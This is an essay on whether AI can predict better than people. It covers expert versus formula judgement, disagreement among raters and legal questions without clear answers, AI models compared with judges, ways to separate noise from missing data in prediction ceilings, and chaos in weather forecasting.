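Clinicians have objected that a formula can't account for unusual facts. In the standard example, which Meehl himself supplied, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knew this would overrule the formula.

Grove and Meehl reply that most supposed broken legs are not real exceptions. When expert and formula agree, they are right equally often, so if experts were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would do better overall, and they don't. Grove and Meehl admit a gap in this argument: experts might overrule the formula wisely on rare occasions and lose the benefit through inconsistency elsewhere. They knew of no study that had tested this. In any case, the broken leg is a fact that the formula doesn't have. A formula that included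 it would also have predicted that the professor would stay home.

Another objection is that every person is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Recht quotes, wrote that a particular delinquent does not have an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of similar delinquents do, since he will either reoffend or not. Grove and Meehl respond with the example of a dictator who makes a prisoner play one round of Russian roulette and lets him choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five. The prisoner will either live or die, but it still matters which gun he picks.

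Defenders of expert judgement also say that the studies used the wrong experts. Dawes answers that they have had 25 years to produce the right ones. Of the 29 psychologists in the first row of his table, five beat a formula with equal weights and none beat the fitted formula. Practice doesn't seem to close the gap either. Judges who saw the correct answer after each of 861 cases still did far worse than a formula that gave equal weight to four facts.

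Medicine provides better grounds for doubt. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found that diagnostic rules and doctors' judgement missed a similar proportion of diagnoses in 78% of 46 comparisons. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (2026) found that standard warning scores did not clearly outperform the judgement of emergency staff. Simple rules don't always outperform clinicians, and we can't infer from the older studies how much improvement over clinicians is possible in a modern hospital.

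Those studies don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitics either, since they concern health and behaviour, and their margins are mostly modest. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with trained people who have simple automated tools, and a formula that adds up three numbers is a very simple tool. An admissions committee that adopted one would immediately use up some of its room for improvement, though Dawes found committees reluctant to do so. When he proposed a points system for allocating cuts to fellowships, his colleagues told him that "you can't systemize human judgment", but they adopted such a system six months later.

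The studies show that a low ceiling on accuracy need not sit at the human level. In *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil* (2026), a review of the pair's earlier book, Collins similarly objects that the book treats low accuracy as a failure of prediction. If a school wants to find the tenth of its pupils who most need help, choosing a tenth at random will find 10% of them, while a model with an R² of only 0.2 will find close to 30%. Collins thinks that a simple rule with a low R² can still be a good improvement on human judgement.

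Dawes's formula for choosing graduate students had a correlation of 0.4 with their later success, against 0.2 for the admissions committee. A university dean dismissed the formula, writing, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that, when the correlations are squared, the formula explained 16% of the variation in success, four times the committee's 4%. He also doubted the dean's assumption that somebody could predict the other 84%. The applicants were about 20 years old, and their careers would depend on events such as whom they fell in love with, whether they drank, and whether the research group they joined broke up. Dawes thought it remarkable that anyone could predict even 16%.

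## The view that some questions have no right answer to be better at

Meehl's formulas could beat the experts because somebody could check later who had been right, for example by seeing whether a prisoner had broken parole. Nobody can check in the same way whether a joke about a dead politician was offensive, or whether a judge should have shown mercy. If such questions have no right answer, no machine can answer them more accurately than people do, however intelligent it is.

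### Sixty to forty

Suppose 100 well-informed people read the joke. Sixty of them think a website should remove it, and 40 think it should stay. The website's software has to do one or the other, so no answer it gives can agree with more than 60% of them. More facts about the joke or the politician won't help, because these people already have them. They differ over how much free speech matters compared with the feelings of a grieving family.

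People have the same 60% ceiling but don't automatically reach it. A rater who gives their own opinion will agree with another randomly chosen rater only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A machine that always gave the majority's answer would agree 60% of the time. That would make it better than a typical rater at giving the majority's answer, but it wouldn't show that the joke should be removed.

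Now suppose the 100 people are looking at a blurred photograph of a number plate, and 60 of them read one character as a B while 40 read it as an 8. The split is the same, but this time there is a true answer. If each person independently has a 60% chance of reading the character correctly, the majority of five people will be right 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 people about 98% of the time. This is why companies often have several people label each item and then combine the votes, a practice that *When Annotators Disagree* describes. Asking another thousand people about the joke would only tell us more precisely that opinion is split 60 to 40. (Voting can fail for the number plate too, if a speck of mud makes everyone misread it in the same way.)

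We can't tell from the votes alone which kind of question we have. Asking the same people again helps, because someone who was guessing or not paying attention will often change their answer, while someone with a settled opinion will usually repeat it.

### Separating slips from opinions

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used repeated answers to re-examine software that detects toxic online comments. Its main dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, has 1.8 million comments, each judged by four to ten people. Researchers normally treat the majority judgment on each comment as the truth. By that standard, a popular model had an AUC of 0.973, so the problem looked almost solved.

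Gordon and colleagues define a rater's "primary label" as the answer they would give most often if they judged the same comment many times without remembering their earlier answers. Any other answer is a slip. If a rater slips with probability p, two of their answers to the same comment will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The researchers could therefore estimate p from how often people contradicted themselves in the dataset's roughly 100,000 repeat judgements. When 55% to 60% of raters had called a comment toxic, people who saw it twice contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which makes p about 0.18.

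With p known, the share of raters q who really hold a view follows from the share s who expressed it:

$$q = \frac{s - p}{1 - 2p}$$

Correcting for slips changes an observed split of 60 to 40 to about 65 to 35. The slips had made opinion look a little more evenly divided than it was, but most of the disagreement remains.

The researchers then scored the model against individual raters' primary labels instead of the majority verdict. Its AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726, and its recall, the share of "toxic" labels it matched, fell from 0.827 to 0.499. A hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority verdict scored about the same, with an AUC of 0.734 and a recall of 0.494. It missed about half of the "toxic" labels because most raters had found those comments acceptable.

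Gordon and colleagues describe the imaginary classifier's scores as the highest any classifier could achieve, which is true of accuracy but not of AUC, a measure of ranking. A classifier that can only answer yes or no treats a comment that 40% of people find toxic the same as one that nobody finds toxic. Ranking comments by the share of people who object would give a higher AUC. The lower AUC is still relevant to a website that has to either keep or remove each comment.

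For other tasks they report the best possible accuracy, both with every label counted and with the estimated slips removed:

| Task | Every label counted | Slips removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grading articles as credible, not credible or unsure | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Rating adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Naming the object in a photograph | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Choosing the right meaning of a word | 98.7% | 99.7% |

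The figures are rough. Only the web-page data included repeat judgements, so for the other three tasks the researchers had to estimate slips from patterns across raters. When they tested their method on a set of Jigsaw comments that some people had judged at least three times, it removed only 27% of the error in measured accuracy. This imprecision is much too small to explain the difference between grading credibility and choosing the meaning of a word.

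### Disagreement that isn't error

Some differences between raters have nothing to do with values. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) gives the example of asking a friend if everything is OK and getting the reply "I'm just mad at my agent," which could mean yes or no. She proposes the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between people's answers, as opposed to lapses of attention. She avoids "disagreement" because it suggests that the different answers can't all be right. She objects to the usual practice of scoring software against a single "gold" answer because it can penalise reasonable answers.

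Companies train chatbots on data recording which of several answers people prefer, and people often disagree. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two of these datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Pure error explained less than a quarter of those disagreements.

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters agreed on only about 25% of items. Unanimity is a strict measure, since even if each of five people has an 80% chance of saying yes, all five will agree only about a third of the time. When AI models graded the same items with a yes or no, their scores rose from about 0.76 where human agreement was weakest to 0.93 where it was complete. So a grader's low score may be due more to the question than to the grader.

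Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a test of whether a task has one shared truth. They used a dataset in which four people read 500 pairs of sentences, judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, and explained each answer. Two months later the same people reviewed all the answers and explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. If there is one truth and some items are just hard, whether a reviewer accepts an answer should depend mainly on the item. If people have different standards, it should depend more on who is reviewing, and some pairs of people should regularly accept each other's reasoning.

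The variance between reviewers was 1.16, compared with 0.94 between items and 0.23 for particular pairs of people. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a shared one. The figures look more like a mixture of the two, since the item mattered almost as much as the reviewer. They also can't be very precise, because the study had only four people.

The researchers also warn that two people may agree consistently because they share a bad habit, or because they are the only two with the relevant expertise. Stable disagreement therefore doesn't establish that a question has no right answer, because one side may be consistently wrong, like people who believe the Earth is flat.

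### Hart, Dworkin and the superhuman judge

Philosophers of law have long argued about whether hard legal questions have right answers. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this uncertainty at the edges of a rule "open texture", and thinks even careful drafting can't remove it.

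One reason is that lawmakers can't foresee every case, and another is that their aims are incomplete. The people who banned vehicles never decided whether peace and quiet in the park matters more than a child's pleasure in a toy car, so interviewing them wouldn't uncover the answer. Hart concludes that in such cases the judge has to choose, and by choosing makes a little new law.

A recent American case raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. One of the appeal judges asked an AI model and found its answer helpful, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, although the point didn't decide the case.

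On Hart's view, a machine could be a superhuman judge in clear cases by missing fewer precedents and making fewer mistakes. In cases at the edges of the rules, it couldn't be more accurate about the law, because the law doesn't determine an answer. It might still choose more wisely, as one legislator may be wiser than another, but people with different values would disagree about whether it had.

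Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, replied that hard cases do have right answers. His favourite example was *Riggs v. Palmer*, decided in New York in 1889. A young man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under his will. The will was valid, and nothing in the statute on wills disqualified a murderer, but the court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. The judges disagreed, but they argued about what the law already required, and none of them thought they were free to choose.

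Dworkin took this to show that law includes principles as well as rules. He thought the right answer in a hard case is the one that follows from the best justification of the legal system's past decisions as a whole. No real judge could work this out fully, so his essay *Hard Cases* (1975) imagines a judge called Hercules, with "superhuman skill, learning, patience and acumen". If Dworkin is right, a judge could in principle be much better than any human. But nobody has an agreed set of right answers to use in identifying such a judge. The best justification depends partly on moral judgement, so two equally learned candidates could reach opposite verdicts. Dworkin would say that at least one of them was wrong, but he couldn't prove which.

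### An AI and federal judges on the same appeal

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. They varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision or went against it. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more.

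Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that federal judges and law students had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The students had decided in much the same way, while the judges had responded to sympathy rather than precedent.

The researchers then tried to make the model judge more like a human. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it to take sympathy into account. Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) reports that the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. That summary, which an AI model drafted and the researchers edited, concludes from this that the tendency is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. Failed prompts can't establish that, because a model trained differently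 might have judged differently.

In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described another experiment, about which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes, while the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

The human side of this comparison resembles an earlier experiment by Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident, and found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, add that the judges' decisions were less predictable than expected even under seemingly clear rules. Some judges who were supposed to apply a flexible modern standard tended to follow the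 old, rigid rule instead. Hart and Dworkin would both count misapplying a clear rule as a mistake, so a machine could outperform human judges at applying such rules.

Sympathy for one side had no detectable effect on the 61 judges, although it had influenced the judges in the war crimes case. Only about eight judges saw each version of either case, so it's unclear how much sympathy affects judges in general.

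### Is the strict judge the better judge?

Posner suspects that strict rule-following is a weakness. He points out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asks, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Experienced judges may have learned when following a precedent would be unjust. Kieffaber (2025) argues nearly the opposite in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, that consistent textualists, who think judges should apply the words of the law as written, ought to welcome machine judges.

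The comparison with students is weak evidence. Students lack many things that judges have, and the experiment doesn't show that indifference to sympathy is what makes them unfit to judge. Experienced judges' response to sympathy isn't necessarily wisdom either, because they might just be kinder to people they like.

Hart would ask whether the weak precedent settled the issue in the war crimes appeal. If it didn't, neither verdict was a legal mistake in his view. Dworkin would ask whether the judges' sympathy reflected a principle already in the law, such as proportion in punishment, or was only a prejudice. More experiments of the same kind wouldn't answer either question. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran conclude that whether AI will replace judges may depend less on progress in AI than on "jurisprudential questions that have stumped scholars for centuries".

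### What a machine could still do better

A machine might be better than people at treating like cases alike, even if nobody agrees on the right treatment. Human judges can be swayed by factors that no theory of law defends. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* that the order in which judges hear evidence can affect their decisions.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences chosen by AI models with those chosen by judges, and found that every model stayed closer to the judges' average than the judges did. The judges' average may itself be wrong, so this doesn't support the paper's suggestion that the models were closer to any plausible correct sentence. If judges give six years on average and the right sentence is three, a model that always says six is further off than a lenient judge who says four. The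 models' sentences were less scattered, though, which matters to a defendant whose punishment depends on which judge is free that day. But *LLMs in Court* found that leading models interpret legal material differently from one another, and that minor changes to a prompt can alter their legal conclusions.

A machine could also predict what different people would say. No single answer about the joke can please more than 60% of people, but a prediction that 60% will want it removed can be exactly right. With more data about the raters, software might also predict each person's verdict correctly far more than 60% of the time.

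Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. Their 555 American participants rated how appropriate 555 kinds of behaviour were, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus, from 0 to 9. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted the average ratings with an R² of 0.89, and its predictions were closer to those averages than any participant's own ratings were. Three later models beat 96% to 99% of participants.

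The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the models had to predict the average while the participants gave their own ratings. A participant who likes people singing on buses would have scored badly even if they knew that most passengers don't. Strimling and colleagues argue that people rating appropriateness are estimating a shared norm, which is plausible but doesn't make the two tasks the same. The models also made some odd errors. For example, GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while the human average was 6.4. Predicting an average is also easier than predicting who will disagree. *STABLEVAL* (2026) cites several studies in which language models often failed to capture patterns of disagreement, particularly on tasks that require emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

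A third possibility is to find an answer that more people accept. The 60% ceiling assumes that the website can only keep or remove the joke. If it could hide the joke behind a warning, perhaps 80% of people would be content. Xu and colleagues describe an AI mediator that helped small groups find common ground on divisive political issues by turning their written opinions into a shared statement. The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) reports another experiment, in which sixteen American law professors rated answers to 40 questions about contract law without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answers to those of other professors. The answers were meant for students and were not rulings, but the researchers chose law because so many legal questions depend on judgement.

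### If there are moral facts

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. If they are right, agreement with raters is a bad measure of moral skill. A machine that condemned slavery in a society where most educated people accepted it would have been right but scored terribly. The 60% ceiling would then limit only how many people agree with an answer. A more intelligent machine might know more about right and wrong, just as it might know more about chemistry.

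J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), used moral disagreement as an argument against moral realism. He thought people's moral views differ mainly because they live differently, not because some perceive moral facts more clearly. Derek Parfit, a realist, replied in *On What Matters* (2011) that much disagreement comes from ignorance, bias or confused reasoning, and that people would largely agree under ideal conditions.

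If Parfit is right, some of what looks like disagreement about values is really error, and a machine with good arguments might bring the 40 people and the 60 closer to agreement. But agreement wouldn't prove that the machine had found the truth, because a sufficiently persuasive machine could also convince everyone of a falsehood.

### Skill and authority

Being better at answering a question doesn't give anyone the authority to settle it. A football fan watching a replay may be better placed than the referee to see that a goal was offside, but the referee's decision is the one that counts. The same is true of judges.

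Much of the opposition to AI judges is about authority. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an American appeals court, commenting on a trial judge who had used AI in his work, quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". A society could accept that principle and choose not to be governed by a machine's answers, even if it believed they were better.

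Afrouzi makes a stronger claim in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. He argues that a valid ruling must rest on reasons of the right kind, while an AI's output rests on correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. So even a machine that accurately predicted what a good judge would decide wouldn't produce valid rulings. If he is right, greater accuracy can't remove this limit on AI judges. But the argument depends on his account of how AI systems work, and a future system might reach its decisions differently.

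Posner has a similar worry, that the reasons an AI gives may not be what drives its decisions. But he also thinks that human judges' published reasons often differ from their real ones, so this can't be the whole case for preferring humans. For a close call, he said in his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Nobody is better than anyone else at flipping a coin, but he wants somebody to hold responsible for the result.

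## How to tell noise from missing data

Whether a woman had a baby last year can be settled, unlike whether a judge was right to show mercy, so when models predict births badly, the cause must be noise, missing data or learning error. Researchers have several ways to find out which, each with its own assumption, and some can give only a lower bound on the best possible accuracy.

Births are a good test case. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models learned from a survey that asked roughly 1,000 people about their health, relationships and plans. Others learned from government registers covering 4 million people. The organisers scored the models by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of people who had a child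 that a model finds and the share of its picks that are right. A perfect score is 1. The best survey model found 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of its picks were right, so its F1 was 0.76. The best register model scored 0.59.

### What a score can prove

A model can beat the ceiling only by luck, so its score on held-out data, meaning cases not used in its training, is a lower bound on the ceiling. The score alone can't show whether the ceiling is higher. A low score therefore doesn't show that the outcomes are random, because a model can also score badly on predictable events such as eclipses.

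Even the lower bound is valid only if the features don't leak the outcome and there are enough held-out cases. The survey had only 395, and Sivak and colleagues give the winning score a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 0.83. Choosing the best of 69 entries also tends to favour a lucky one, so the organisers limited each team to five submissions.

### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's held-out score changes as it trains on more cases. For the best register model, the gains became marginal after about 100,000 people. If the curve stays flat, millions more records of the same kind won't help that model much. But it may not stay flat, because an error that shrinks slowly enough will look constant over any limited range, as *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* points out.

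The model itself may also be too crude. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*. Suppose an outcome depends on two yes-or-no facts. It never happens when both are false and always happens when both are true. A simple model counts the true facts and predicts a probability of 0, 0.5 or 1. If either fact alone gives a 50% chance of the outcome, the model's probabilities are correct and its squared error of 0.125 is irreducible. If instead one fact alone gives a 90% chance and the other only 10%, the counting model's learning curve would still flatten at 0.125, but a model that treated the facts separately would get the error down to 0.045.

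Researchers can guard against this by trying larger and more flexible models. If neither more cases nor a bigger model helps, learning error is probably small. Neither test can show whether unrecorded features would improve the predictions. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* gives an extreme case in which all the training data come from a place where outcomes are fair coin tosses, but the question is about another place, where a hidden switch fixes the outcome. More cases from the first place would not help, so the learning curve is flat, even though the outcome in question contains no noise and one observation from the second place would reveal it.

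### Matching identical cases

A more direct method is to find pairs of cases with identical records and count how often their outcomes differ. Suppose each case with a certain record has probability p of the outcome. Two such cases differ if exactly one has the outcome, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which is half of that, so half the rate at which matched pairs differ estimates the irreducible squared error.

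If matched pairs differ 30% of the time, the average p(1 − p) is 0.15. If 30% of the whole group has the outcome, the total variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The highest possible R² is then

$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{0.15}{0.21} \approx 0.29$$

No model that uses only those features can do better in the long run, however large it is, but a model with other features might. In the railway example, pairs of trains on the same line would differ 45% of the time, but pairs that also had the same ferry connection would differ only 36% of the time.

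Unlike a held-out score, this method estimates the ceiling itself, so its result can be too high or too low. With 1,000 pairs, the estimate of 0.29 could have come out between about 0.22 and 0.35 by chance alone.

Exact matches are also scarce. Thirty yes-or-no questions allow more than a billion different records, so in a survey with thousands of questions, no two people are likely to match. Researchers have to match on a few features or accept near matches, so some pairs will have different outcomes because of facts that a model could have used, and the estimated ceiling will be too low. Matching relatives causes the opposite error. Two brothers share much that their records leave out, so their outcomes agree more often than those of two strangers with the same records, and the estimated ceiling is too high.

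### How complete is a theory?

An accuracy of 55% would be striking for predicting whether a share price will rise, and dreadful for predicting the movement of a planet. Fudenberg and colleagues make this comparison in an earlier draft, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019). They propose judging a theory by the share of the possible improvement that it achieves, which they call its completeness:

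$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{irreducible}}}$$

Here E is the prediction error, and the naive error comes from some simple rule such as guessing at random.

To estimate the irreducible error, they use laboratory experiments in which many people answer the same question. In one experiment, 179 students in Zurich considered the same 50 lotteries, each with two possible prizes. For each lottery, they stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to it. Someone who knows only the prizes and the odds can do no better than predict the average answer for each lottery, so the error of those predictions is roughly the irreducible error.

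The table's squared error was 65.58. The naive rule, which assumed that people value a lottery at its average payout, had an error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, had an error of 68.43, which makes it 92% complete. Its predictions of individual answers are still often far off because students differ, but no rival theory could do much better from the prizes and odds alone. A better prediction would need information about the student, such as their answers to other lotteries.

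In another experiment, people tried to write down random-looking sequences of heads and tails. Guessing would give a squared error of 0.25, and a theory of people's mistakes reduced this by only 0.0008. That was still 14% of the possible improvement, so even the best prediction from someone's previous seven tosses would leave an error of about 0.244.

A completeness score applies only to the questions used to measure it. For example, a theory of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another. The score also favors flexible theories, because researchers tune them to the data before scoring them. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version of the score that is lower for theories that fit well only at a few settings.

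When there are too few matches for a table, researchers can use the best machine learning model they have instead. But the best possible score may be higher than the model's, so the theory may be less complete than it appears.

### Ceilings from graded labels

We can also estimate a ceiling without matching cases or training a model. If we knew the probability p for each case, the best yes-or-no call would be wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, average that smaller number over all cases to get the lowest possible error. For trains on the two railway lines, that error is the average of 0.3 and 0.4, or 35%, which agrees with the ceiling of 65% accuracy.

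p is hard to estimate. Ishida and colleagues used a set of photographs, each labelled by about 50 people, and took the share who chose an answer as its probability. One image-recognition model then appeared to make fewer errors than the theoretical minimum. It had been scored against the official labels, which drew on the search terms used to find each picture, while the 50 people had seen only a tiny, blurred copy and were less sure what it showed. When the researchers scored the model against those people's labels instead, its error was level with or slightly above the minimum.

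A task looks easier than it is when few raters label it. If opinion on a question is evenly split, the lowest possible error is 50%. But three raters will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one the rest of the time, so the formula gives an average of 25%. Careless answers make a task look harder than it is.

These errors can change the conclusion. Inoshita studied emotion labels from between three and four raters per text. The estimated irreducible share of one classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimation method. Taken literally, 103% would mean the classifier had exceeded the performance ceiling. Inoshita treats such a result as a sign of a bad estimate, and uses separate groups of raters to estimate the ceiling and to score the classifier, so that one rater's mistakes can't affect both.

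For future events, a crowd's votes don't give p, and even well-calibrated forecasts may not. Someone who gives every train a 55% chance of arriving on time is perfectly calibrated, because 55% of trains do. But using that forecast as p in the formula would put the lowest possible error at 45% instead of 35%.

Ishida and colleagues converted reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference into probabilities of acceptance, assumed that chance decided the rest, and concluded that the best possible predictor would get between 6.8% and 9.6% of decisions wrong, depending on the year. That is at best a limit for someone who sees only the scores. Someone who had also read the papers might do better.

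### Adding a new source of data

The most direct way to tell noise from missing data is to collect something new and see whether predictions improve.

In the Dutch contest, the survey's most valuable question was whether people intended to have a child, which the registers don't record. A model that used only the answer to this question had an F1 of 0.64, and two of the strongest models did much worse without it. After the organisers adjusted for the larger share of new parents in the survey, the best register model still did no better than the best survey model.

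Sivak and colleagues retrained the best survey model on people who also had predictions from the register model, and it scored 0.63. Adding those predictions as a feature raised the score to 0.68, though the exact size of the gain is uncertain because so few people were held out. Further tests suggested that the register model contributed both new variables and patterns that the survey was too small to reveal. So missing data explains only part of the gain, and a higher score can reflect less learning error as well as new information.

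If the score doesn't rise, that source didn't help that model, but another source or a combination of sources still might. Suppose a train is late whenever exactly one of two signals is red, and each signal is independently red half the time. A researcher who tested the signals one at a time would discard both, because neither helps predict delays alone, even though together they predict every delay.

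### Why agreement between models proves little

An outcome isn't necessarily random just because many different models fail on the same cases. The best register model in the Dutch contest was a collection of decision trees, with an F1 of 0.59. A language model and a neural network designed to process life histories both scored 0.57. The top five register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child, and combining models didn't help.

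This agreement between such different methods is good evidence that a cleverer algorithm wouldn't have helped much, since they are unlikely to share the same learning errors. It is weak evidence of noise, because the models also shared their data. Ten models trained on railway records without a ferry column would all give every coastal train a 0.4 chance of being on time, but a person with a ferry timetable would predict better than any of them.

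*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* tested this with groups of eight small neural networks. A hidden switch set the chance of an outcome at either 10% or 90%, and the data the networks received did not reveal its position. Disagreement within a group fell from 0.23 to 0.0004 during training, on a scale where the uncertainty of a fair coin toss is 0.69. The uncertainty from not knowing the switch's position stayed at 0.37. The networks' agreement showed only that they had all learned the best forecast available to them, which was 50%.

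### Critics of the distinction

Machine learning researchers usually call noise "aleatoric" uncertainty and uncertainty from lack of knowledge "epistemic". A common way to measure them is to train several models, then take the models' average uncertainty as aleatoric and their disagreement as epistemic.

These measures don't fully separate noise from missing data. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes tests in which aleatoric measures detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic measures did, although unfamiliarity is a lack of knowledge. Epistemic measures also predicted disagreement among human labellers as well as aleatoric measures did. The paper concludes that nobody can separate the two kinds of uncertainty exactly. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) cites other results in which aleatoric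 measures detected unfamiliar inputs better than epistemic measures did.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the difficulty to vocabulary, because researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" inconsistently for several different ideas. By contrast, *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) describes a recent defence of the distinction. It holds that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what a researcher is allowed to change, such as the number of cases, the features or the type of model. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric in one study and epistemic in another.

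That defence seems right, and the ferry timetable in the railway example illustrates it. The criticisms are most damaging to tools that try to infer the split from trained models. They don't affect the matched-pairs calculation, which fixes the features in advance and applies only to them.

### A ceiling for all possible data

Researchers can therefore estimate a ceiling for a given set of features, sometimes quite accurately. They can't estimate one for all the data anyone might ever collect, which is why Yan and Rahal call the final limit unknowable. To argue that such a limit exists, researchers have to explain how the outcome arises and where chance enters, as Martin and colleagues did with the simulated network they built to study retweets.

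Sivak and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much chance limits predictions of births. In their simulated population, births depended only on age, partnership, the intention to have a child, and chance. Conception was random from month to month for couples who wanted a child, and some pregnancies and some contraception failed. A model given the first three facts reached an F1 of 0.94 on a population like the survey's if contraceptive failure caused 1% of births, and 0.86 if it caused 17%. The best model on real data scored 0.76, so these kinds of chance explain only part of its error.

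The simulated ceiling depends on what the researchers chose to treat as chance. The simulation treats differences in fertility between people of the same age as chance. To have a baby within three years, a couple must conceive within about 27 months. If their probability of conceiving is 20% a month, only about one couple in 400 will fail to conceive in that time, but if it is 5%, one in four will. A medical test might detect some of these differences, which would raise the ceiling. However, the simulated couples never separate or change their minds, and including unpredictable events of that kind would lower it. Sivak and colleagues think the true ceiling is probably lower than their estimate, but they accept that better knowledge of reproduction could make some of what they call chance predictable.

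## Limits that no amount of data or intelligence removes

Physics, game theory and mathematics all give reasons why some things would stay unpredictable no matter what anyone measured, and some of these reasons are proofs. But a limit rules out superhuman performance only if it applies to every predictor and people have already reached it. People have not reached most of the famous limits.

### Chaos and the weather

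Chaos alone sets no fixed limit on forecasting. Two nearly identical states of the atmosphere drift apart, and the gap between them keeps doubling until they are no more alike than two random days. If the gap takes d days to double, a starting error of size e reaches the size E that ruins a forecast after

$$T = d \, \log_2 \frac{E}{e}$$

days. With a doubling time of one day, halving the starting error buys one more day. Making it a thousand times smaller buys about ten. The precision soon becomes absurd, but no particular day is out of reach in principle.

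In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), Lorenz proposed that weather forecasts have a time limit that better measurements cannot remove. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from single clouds to waves that circle the planet, and errors grow faster in the smaller ones. Better instruments confine the error to smaller motions, but it soon spreads to the larger ones, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, in *The Real Butterfly Effect* (2020), illustrates this with gains that halve each time: five days, then two and a half, and so on, which never add up to more than ten. In Lorenz's simple model, clouds were predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the largest motions for a few weeks.

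Hossenfelder's title comes from a paper by Tim Palmer and two mathematicians, *The real butterfly effect* (2014), which left open whether the standard equations of fluid flow really have such a horizon. The main evidence comes from simulations. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig ran a conventional physics-based model with starting errors ranging from today's level down to a thousandth of it. The first tenfold reduction lengthened the forecast steadily. After that the gains shrank, and the horizon levelled off at about 12 or 13 days by their measure. Today's starting errors would have to shrink about tenfold before this barrier became forecasters' main problem.

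### Skill at thirty days, in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI model that predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to predict the next six. They ran a forecast from a date in 2020, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error. They then repeatedly adjusted those numbers slightly and reran the forecast.

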